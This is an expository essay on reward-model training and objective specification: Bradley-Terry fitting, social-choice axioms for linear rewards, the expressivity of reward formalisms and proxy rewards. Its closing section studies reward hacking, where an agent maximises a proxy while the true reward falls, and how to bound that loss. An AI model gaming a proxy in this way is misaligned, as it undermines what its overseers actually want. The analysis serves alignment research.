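A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small addition. The network reads a prompt x and a complete response y, and turns them into a list of numbers, the embedding φ(x, y). A final linear layer, the reward head, takes the product of this list with one learned vector θ:

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y)

The language model's linear reward has the same form as a pretrained agent's reward, φ(s)·z, but the reward head scores a finished response once instead of summing discounted rewards over states. Because the embedding covers the whole text, it can in principle record earlier events that a reward on single states would miss. Developers still have to train the chatbot on the score before it affects the chatbot's behaviour.

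Another difference is that an agent's features are fixed before anyone gives it a task, whereas developers typically train the embedding, which supplies the features, together with the head, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) note in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Most of the theorems below assume a frozen embedding.

Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap in reward into a probability:

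P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, and 0.69 gives about 67 per cent. The loss for each recorded choice is −log P, and training adjusts θ to minimise the total loss.

### Linear social choice

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treat this training as a kind of election. In their model, which they call linear social choice, each response has a fixed list of features. Each person has a vector of weights and ranks responses by the weighted sum. The combined ranking must also come from a single vector. They test methods of combining rankings against two main requirements:

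- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, the combined ranking places it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce it, then it must be the combined ranking.

Every standard voting method satisfies Pareto optimality when any ranking is allowed as the result. Ge and colleagues proved that training a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with many other convex losses, can violate both requirements.

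### A unanimous preference reversed

Their proof uses three responses and a near copy of each, but four responses are enough to show the problem. Suppose the features are a response's length in words and its courtesy on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of three people have the vector (1, 2), so they like long responses and value a point of courtesy as much as two words. The third has the vector (−1, 0) and cares only that responses are short. The last column gives the reward that Bradley–Terry training fits to all their comparisons, relative to response C.

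| Response | Words | Courtesy | Score for the two | Score for the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 100 | 500 | −300 | 0.867 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 400 | −200 | 0.539 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| D | 99 | 1 | 101 | −99 | −0.001 |

All three people prefer D to C, but the fitted reward ranks C above D. The reward increases by 0.0033 for each word and 0.0021 for each point of courtesy, so losing one word to gain one point of courtesy lowers it.

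The gap between C and D is tiny, but the same weights apply to responses outside the training data. On the same scale, a 200-word response with no courtesy scores 0.33 and a 100-word response with full courtesy scores 0.21, although all three people would choose the second.

The vector (1, 2) gives a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, but training doesn't find it because of how the loss treats disagreement. People split two to one on five of the six pairs, and the loss on such a pair is lowest when the reward gap is 0.69. C and D, the unanimous pair, differ so little that their gap is close to 0 for any moderate weights, so the loss on this pair hardly changes. The disputed pairs therefore determine the weights almost entirely. A and B differ only in length, so length needs a substantial weight. That weight already accounts for much of the gap between B and C, so courtesy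 has to account for less of it.

If people agreed about everything, training could make the weights θ larger until every pair had a low loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that disagreement limits the length of θ, because large reward gaps on disputed pairs increase the loss. Comparisons that are common, or between very different responses, have the most influence on how training sets θ within this limit.

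The fitted vector is roughly 0.001 times the majority's vector minus 0.002 times the third person's, so training in effect gives the third person a negative weight. A linear reward agrees with unanimous preferences in every possible comparison only if it is a sum of people's vectors with no negative weights. This is a geometric result related to Harsanyi's theorem.

The failure requires both the loss and the restriction to linear rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every response can have its own reward, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. In the example, D scores 0.56 against the other three responses and C scores 0.22, so training ranks D above C, as everyone does.

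Halpern and colleagues also warn that near copies can distort training, which matters because language models produce many versions of the same answer. In the example, without D, a near copy of C, the fitted weight on courtesy would be exactly 0. Adding D raises it to about 0.64 of the weight on a word, mostly because comparisons with C now count twice.

### A voting rule with a linear result

Ge and colleagues first tried penalising the reward only when it disagrees with a majority, which satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But a rule based only on which response wins each majority vote treats a unanimous vote the same as a narrow one, and they proved that no such rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if its result must be linear.

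Their solution adapts the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in majority votes:

1. Count each response's majority wins.
2. Consider only linear rankings that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Give first place to the response with the most wins among those that such a ranking can put first.
4. Keep that choice and fill the remaining places in the same way.

Linear programs check which responses can take each place in the ranking. In the example, A has three wins, B two, D one and C none. The vector (1, 2) produces the order A, B, D, C, so the rule returns it.

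The rule satisfies both requirements. It also puts first any response that most people rank first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. However, using the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which response the majority prefers in each pair, while most people in real datasets compare only a few pairs. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) studies that situation.

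The result also gives the third person no influence over any disputed pair. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether pairwise majority consistency is desirable for this reason. When two groups split the vote 51 to 49 per cent, the result must match the larger group's ranking, although a compromise may be better whichever group is larger. Pareto optimality is much harder to object to than pairwise majority consistency.

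### More capacity or better comparisons

Most developers will keep training by minimising a loss, so Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a more flexible reward model or better data could make that safe. The voters in their model are written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which guide the comparisons in methods like Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Unanimity on a pair of responses is far more common among three principles than among thousands of people.

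They proved that both requirements can still fail even when a polynomial of any fixed degree replaces the linear reward. Their example needs only two features and three voters, but the number of responses grows with the degree, from 4 for degree 1 to 112 for degree 10. In a later revision, they proved that the Pareto failure can also occur in neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers under the same conditions.

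Each of these proofs starts with a fixed model and constructs a dataset too complicated for it. If the dataset is fixed instead, a flexible enough model can give every response its own reward, and training then ranks the responses by their Borda scores. So extra capacity can restore unanimity on the recorded comparisons, but no fixed amount is enough for every dataset.

Changing the data works better in theory. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that training a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters have different vectors. The guarantee holds for a broad class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry, and extends to pairs of responses that nobody has compared.

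With such data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the voter's vector. Suppose θ goes against some change that every voter likes. Tilting θ towards that change without changing its length can reduce its angle to every voter's vector, and so lower every voter's loss. The original θ therefore couldn't have been the best fit.

According to the revised version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Pareto optimality can fail if comparison vectors are longer in some directions than in others, and pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data. The abstract of the conference version made the stronger claim that uniform coverage would restore these guarantees in general.

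A program can easily equalise lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the example with four responses, this alone puts D above C. Covering all directions evenly is much harder when an embedding has hundreds of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for neglected directions, giving more weight to existing comparisons in those directions and collecting new ones if necessary. They leave open how many comparisons this would take.

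### When no linear reward fits

Sometimes no suitable linear reward exists, unlike in the example, where one existed but training missed it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple case with three responses described by a single feature, which has the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can favour more or less of the feature, but it can't rank the middle response first, even if everyone wants that.

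They also give a general test that uses, for each preference the reward must respect, the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. No linear reward fits if some weighted sum of these differences is zero, where the weights are non-negative and not all 0. In the case with three responses, the differences are 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1, which add up to zero.

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far rewards must depart from linearity to meet the requirements. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's linear reward. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that makes every unanimous preference hold by a chosen margin η. It also enforces the majority preferences, except for some that it drops to break cycles. For m responses, the total slack never needs to exceed about ηm²/4, and some cases require at least half of that.

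A small total slack doesn't by itself show that the linear part fits the preferences, because η can be arbitrarily small. Slack also can't help with new responses, which have no corrections. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second program, LP3, which also penalises the linear part for the preferences it gets wrong, and they use only the linear part afterwards.

They tested LP3 on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of preferences that each linear reward reversed, for 500 questions and 2,000 statements. The full embedding has 768 features.

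| Features | Unanimous: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous: LP3 | All: Bradley–Terry | All: LP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 25.7 | 23.5 |
| 250 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 23.9 | 20.6 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 13.3 |
| 768 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 1.4 |

With all 768 features, some linear reward gets all but 1.4 per cent of these preferences right, so most of Bradley–Terry's errors come from training. With 150 features, both methods reverse about a quarter of the preferences, which suggests that the features cause many of the errors. But LP3 doesn't always find the reward with the fewest errors, so a better one may exist. It also did worse than Bradley–Terry on unanimous preferences in every row except the last.

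These figures measure errors on the same comparisons that the programs used for fitting. If there are no more responses than features, a linear reward can usually produce any ranking, so a good fit with many features may be weak evidence that the reward will work on new statements. The results may also be unfair to Bradley–Terry, because the researchers capped its training at 100 iterations.

Better features can't help when the combined preferences form a cycle. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A perfect fit would need a reward gap of 0.69 at each step, but the gaps around a loop must add up to 0, whatever the features are. Dong and colleagues proved that any reward model's excess loss, compared with a model that predicts every pair's true probability, is exactly the sum of two parts. One comes from differences between responses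 that the embedding discards, and the other from preferences that no single reward can fit, given what the embedding still distinguishes.

A richer embedding lowers the first part, but it can raise the second by revealing cycles that a coarser one had hidden. On ratings of jokes and sushi, Dong and colleagues found that the total was often lowest with an embedding of intermediate size, and they conclude that richer embeddings can make the fit worse. But if an embedding only gains features, every earlier reward is still available, so the best possible fit can't get worse. Where the total rose, training probably failed to find the best reward.

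### Whether values are single directions

Hollender and Kraiczy represent each principle as one direction. They base this assumption on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent many high-level concepts, such as honesty or toxicity, as directions in their internal space.

There is good evidence that some traits relevant to values correspond to directions. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found directions for traits such as sycophancy and malice, and showed that moving the model's internal state along a trait's direction strengthens or weakens that trait. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) found several independent directions, and whole cones of directions, that control whether a model refuses harmful requests, although refusal had previously looked like a single direction.

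*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear reward can favour one side of a circle, as it could in the delivery robot's circular corridor, but it can't favour two opposite points over all the points between them.

A reward head can handle a concept that takes several dimensions if people's approval is a weighted sum of those dimensions, because it can put a weight on each. Steering experiments don't show whether this condition holds. They show that moving along a direction changes what a model does, but for a reward, the positions of responses along that direction must match how people rank them.

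Representing a trait as a single direction can even be a disadvantage. Most people want a chatbot to be tactful without being a flatterer. If the embedding represented tact only as one direction from bluntness to flattery, a linear reward could favor more of it or less, but it could not be highest in the middle.

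## What follows for specifying human values

The results on limits, memory, fairness and the rest support an argument about human values, which has three premises:

1. People value some things for their own sake that concern more than the present moment, such as keeping promises, sharing fairly every day and never harming anyone.
2. No direction over features of the current state ranks policies as these values do.
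3. An agent that ranks policies differently from the people it serves will sometimes act against their values.

If all three are true, an agent that takes its instructions only as a direction ignores some distinctions people care about, however carefully they choose the direction.

### Final values and rules of thumb

A manager who says "never block the fire exit" may value this for its own sake or as a rule of thumb for keeping people safe. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended the rule-of-thumb view, arguing that everyday moral rules are justified by the good they do overall. Harsanyi's theorem supports the idea that overall good is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Robert Nozick instead treated rights as "side constraints", which forbid violating a right even to prevent a larger number of violations.

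Participants in a comment thread on the online essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* have a similar disagreement about human motivation. One thinks that the brain learns from a single reward with many terms, including food, pain and admiration. Another raises the case of a revolutionary who dies under torture without revealing a secret. The first replies that admiration is also a real reward and could outweigh the pain. The example can't settle the disagreement, because a very large weight on loyalty would lead to the same choice as an absolute rule.

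A single reward can combine pain and hunger by giving them different weights in different states, even though pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) concludes that it cannot, arguing that people and animals have several basic objectives that don't reduce to one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the weights can vary by state but argues that biological drives are minimum requirements, which no single reward can represent. This argument assumes that the requirements apply to expected amounts. Such requirements violate the independence axiom, as limits on average harm do, but an animal needs enough water in its actual life, not just on average. Maximising the chance of always having enough is an ordinary expected utility,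 which a reward can express if the state includes the animal's reserves.

The dispute matters less for the argument than it first appears, because even if fairness is only a rule of thumb for total wellbeing, that total may depend on a running count of each person's deliveries, as it did with square-root utilities. Total wellbeing can therefore have exactly the form Harsanyi defended, a sum of individual utilities, and still be impossible to express as a direction over current features.

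The good that a rule serves may also be too complicated to write down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's true reward depends only on outcomes but that nobody can codify it exactly, so the agent has to work with an approximation. A manager in that position may do better to state the rule than to guess at the good behind it.

### The claim that reward is enough

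*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward could produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. The paper distinguishes this proposal from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can express all goals, but also holds that a single reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities.

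This is compatible with the second premise because they use "reward" more broadly. Their agents act on the whole history of their observations and actions, and the environment that produces the reward may depend on that history too. A person can also give the reward by hand, which covers goals of the form "I'll know it when I see it". Such a person can remember what the visitor ordered and reward the right drink, which is impossible with a weighted sum of features of the kitchen.

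A reward could be enough to produce intelligence and still omit nearly everything people want. Silver and colleagues suggest that in a rich environment, almost any reward could lead to intelligence. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to persuade people to help, or build a corporation that collects pebbles.

In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues recommend giving agents several rewards and combining them to suit the person's preferences, because weighted sums rule out some compromises. Suppose one policy makes 10 deliveries a day to the first client and none to the second, another does the reverse, and a third makes 4 to each. No weighted sum with positive weights selects the third policy, because the first two average 5 deliveries per client, so at least one of them always scores higher. However, choosing between the first two by coin-flip also gives each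 client an expected 5 deliveries, which is better for both than 4. The compromise therefore matters only to someone who cares about each day's result or refuses to randomise.

They also argue that an agent with several rewards can adapt immediately when priorities change. Pretrained agents already have this advantage, since they predict the total for each feature and receive the weights later. But they can combine the totals only by adding them.

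*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a more flexible reward that Silver and Sutton have since sketched. A neural network would map the agent's interactions with the user and the environment to a single number. With enough of the history as input, this number could reflect a promise or a running total. But an engineer who then fitted the reward to features of single states would lose that information again.

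### Whether only the best policy matters

A direction that ranks policies wrongly can still be enough for some objectives, because an agent follows only one policy. A large enough penalty selects the right policy for a strict priority, and a reward for using the left door makes an agent use the same door throughout. This doesn't work for a limit that requires going fast on 30 per cent of trips, because no direction makes that the only best policy. A direction also doesn't help a robot without memory serve the right drink.

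Even when the highest-scoring policy is the one a person wants, training may not reach it. In the two-room example, a reward for using the left door gives the highest score to an agent that always goes left, which suits Alice. But it also scores agents that switch doors above one that always goes right, and Alice would accept the agent that always goes right and reject the ones that switch. If training turns an agent that always goes right into one that switches, its score rises but it becomes worse by her standards.

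But a reward only needs to correctly rank the policies that training is likely to produce. If imperfect agents are mostly slow or clumsy versions of the best one, errors elsewhere in the ranking may do no harm. The impossibility proofs don't show how often real agents end up with misranked policies. The third premise is therefore much better supported for objectives whose best policy no direction can select than for objectives where a direction can select the best policy but can't order all the others correctly.

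### Seventeen ways to state an objective

If directions are too limited, a designer needs to know what the alternatives can express. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 methods by the rankings of memoryless policies they can produce. One method can express another if it can produce all the other's rankings in every finite environment. For each of the 17 × 17 = 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first method can express the second.

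Markov rewards cannot express any of the other 16 methods. Five of those methods are also incomparable with each other, because each can express a task that the other four cannot:

| Method | Score of a policy | Something the method cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, with a finite memory | Give a score that jumps when the policy changes very slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a run satisfies a formula | Rank three deterministic policies strictly in a deterministic environment |
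| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Distinguish policies that differ only early in a run |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Discounted reward minus a term that depends on the action probabilities in each state | Rank both same-door policies above both switching ones |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any function of one expected total, such as 1 above a threshold and 0 below it | Make a policy that randomises in two rooms the only best one |

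For example, suppose a robot leaves the hall with probability p at each step. For any p above 0, the robot is certain to leave eventually, so the formula "eventually leave" scores 1, but at p = 0 the formula scores 0. A reward machine's score changes gradually with p, so it can't rank p = 0 below all other values while ranking those values equally.

A more general method, which assigns any number to each complete run, can express reward machines, temporal logic and limit average rewards. A method that assigns any number to each occupancy measure can express all five. The most general method is to rank every policy directly, which can express anything because the user writes out the full ranking.

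The order is different for agents with memory. A reward machine can then distinguish policies with the same occupancy measure, such as one that serves the right drink and one that serves the wrong drink, while a ranking of occupancy measures cannot. Subramani and colleagues leave a full comparison for such agents to future work.

### Expressive power and ease of optimisation

None of the 17 methods is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general, but they did not assess this trade-off.

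Abel and Ho point out that much of the historical interest in rewards has been about computation more than expressivity. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which splits the value of a policy into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. More expressive methods can lose this split or become very large. One way to express every function of the occupancy measure is to combine a separate reward for each possible transition. On a floor of 10,000 squares with five actions, that takes 10,000 × 5 × 10,000 = 500 million rewards.

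Some objectives aren't sums but can still be computed from the first reward and the value of the rest of the run. For example, the lowest reward in a run is the smaller of the first reward and the lowest reward in the rest. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) extends dynamic programming to a class of such rules. Pretrained agents can't easily adopt these rules, because successor features rely on taking the weights outside a sum. The lowest value of φ·w over a run generally isn't the dot product of w with each feature's lowest value.

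Many people may not need the most expressive methods. When only finitely many runs are possible, any ranking that depends only on their probabilities but can't be produced by assigning each run a number must violate the continuity or independence axiom. Subramani and colleagues therefore ask whether methods more expressive than such numbers add much. Someone who accepts both axioms needs a reward with memory, but has no use for a limit on average harm.

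### Four designs

For someone who wants to give instructions to a pretrained agent, the practical choices are these:

| Design | What the user supplies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A direction alone | A reward, or ratings of sampled states | The features may miss a distinction, and the objective may not be a sum |
| A direction plus memory, such as a reward machine | Also a list of the events to remember | An important event may be missing from the list, or a detector may misreport one |
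| A direction plus limits | Also a reward for each limited quantity and a maximum for its total | The agent may exceed a limit while the penalty adjusts, and a low average can hide rare disasters |
| Search over vectors with a separate evaluator | A function that scores predicted behaviour | The predictions may be wrong, and the chosen vector may stop working in a new building |

When a design adds memory, limits or an evaluator, the vector alone can no longer express the user's instructions. A manager who wants promises kept needs memory, and one who wants average damage below 0.3 needs a limit. A manager who wants both can combine the designs, for example by using a reward machine to choose the vector for each phase of a job and an adjustable penalty to control damage within that phase.

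Search is the most flexible design, but it favours vectors that the evaluator overrates. If 1,024 vectors are equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring vector will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. Testing more vectors increases this error, so the engineer should check the winner in a simulator or with a second evaluator.

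### Learning richer objectives from people

People can often judge behaviour more easily than they can write a reward for it, so engineers fit reward models to human judgements, both for chatbots and for other agents. Subramani and colleagues note that many of these models assign a number to each transition, which assumes that a Markov reward can express the task.

In the drinks example, comparisons fail for the same reason as ratings. If the reward depends only on the drink served, a preference for tea after one order cancels out a preference for coffee after another. With equal numbers of each, Bradley–Terry training gives both drinks the same reward and every answer a probability of 50 per cent. The person seems to be guessing, although their answers are consistent. An engineer could detect the mistake by repeating the questions, because a person who was guessing would give different answers.

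A reward model that scores the whole run can learn the pattern, as chatbot reward models can in principle. The agent also needs a memory to act on what the model has learned. According to Subramani and colleagues, existing work on learning reward machines, temporal-logic formulas and average rewards is preliminary. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* leaves learning its aggregation rules from data to future work.

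A model also can't learn some objectives from comparisons of single runs, however flexible it is. A manager who wants a thousand robots to use two entrances equally has no reason to prefer one robot's left turn to another's right turn. To learn what she wants, a program would have to show her the combined behaviour of many robots.

### When the proxy lacks a feature

Even with the right kind of objective, the agent usually optimises a proxy reward, which only approximates the true one. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) examine how much a proxy's correlation with the true reward guarantees. They measure this correlation, r, on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as an experienced porter's. They scale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy.

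Suppose that a new policy's average proxy reward is g. Let D be the chi-squared divergence between its occupancy measure and the reference policy's, a measure of how differently they divide their time. If the new policy goes only where the reference policy sometimes goes, then

gain in true reward ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

The first term is the gain the proxy correctly predicts. The second is the largest possible loss from parts of the true reward that are unrelated to the proxy, such as those due to missing features. If r = 0.7, g = 1 and D = 1.25, the guaranteed gain is 0.34. If the policy gets the same proxy reward by behaving less like the porter, so that D = 5, the true reward could fall by 0.73.

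Liu and colleagues train agents to maximise this guaranteed gain. A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their simulated pandemic, the proxy has a weight of 10 on infections and small weights on how strict and how changeable the rules are. The true reward also includes a political cost, with the same weight as infections.

In tests on worst-case rewards that included features missing from the proxy, the general version did almost as well as before, but the linear version lost some of its advantage. The linear version's assumption helps when the list of features is right. Engineers can use its worst-case weights to identify listed features that the policy handles badly, but not to discover features missing from the list.

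The correlation is hard to measure because that requires the true reward. It also doesn't measure how well the proxy matches the true reward in places the reference policy never visits. If the porter never blocks the fire exit, a proxy that ignores the exit can correlate perfectly with the true reward. The general method would still keep the robot away from the exit because it assumes the worst about unfamiliar behaviour. For the same reason, it would discourage the robot from taking a safe route that the porter had never tried.
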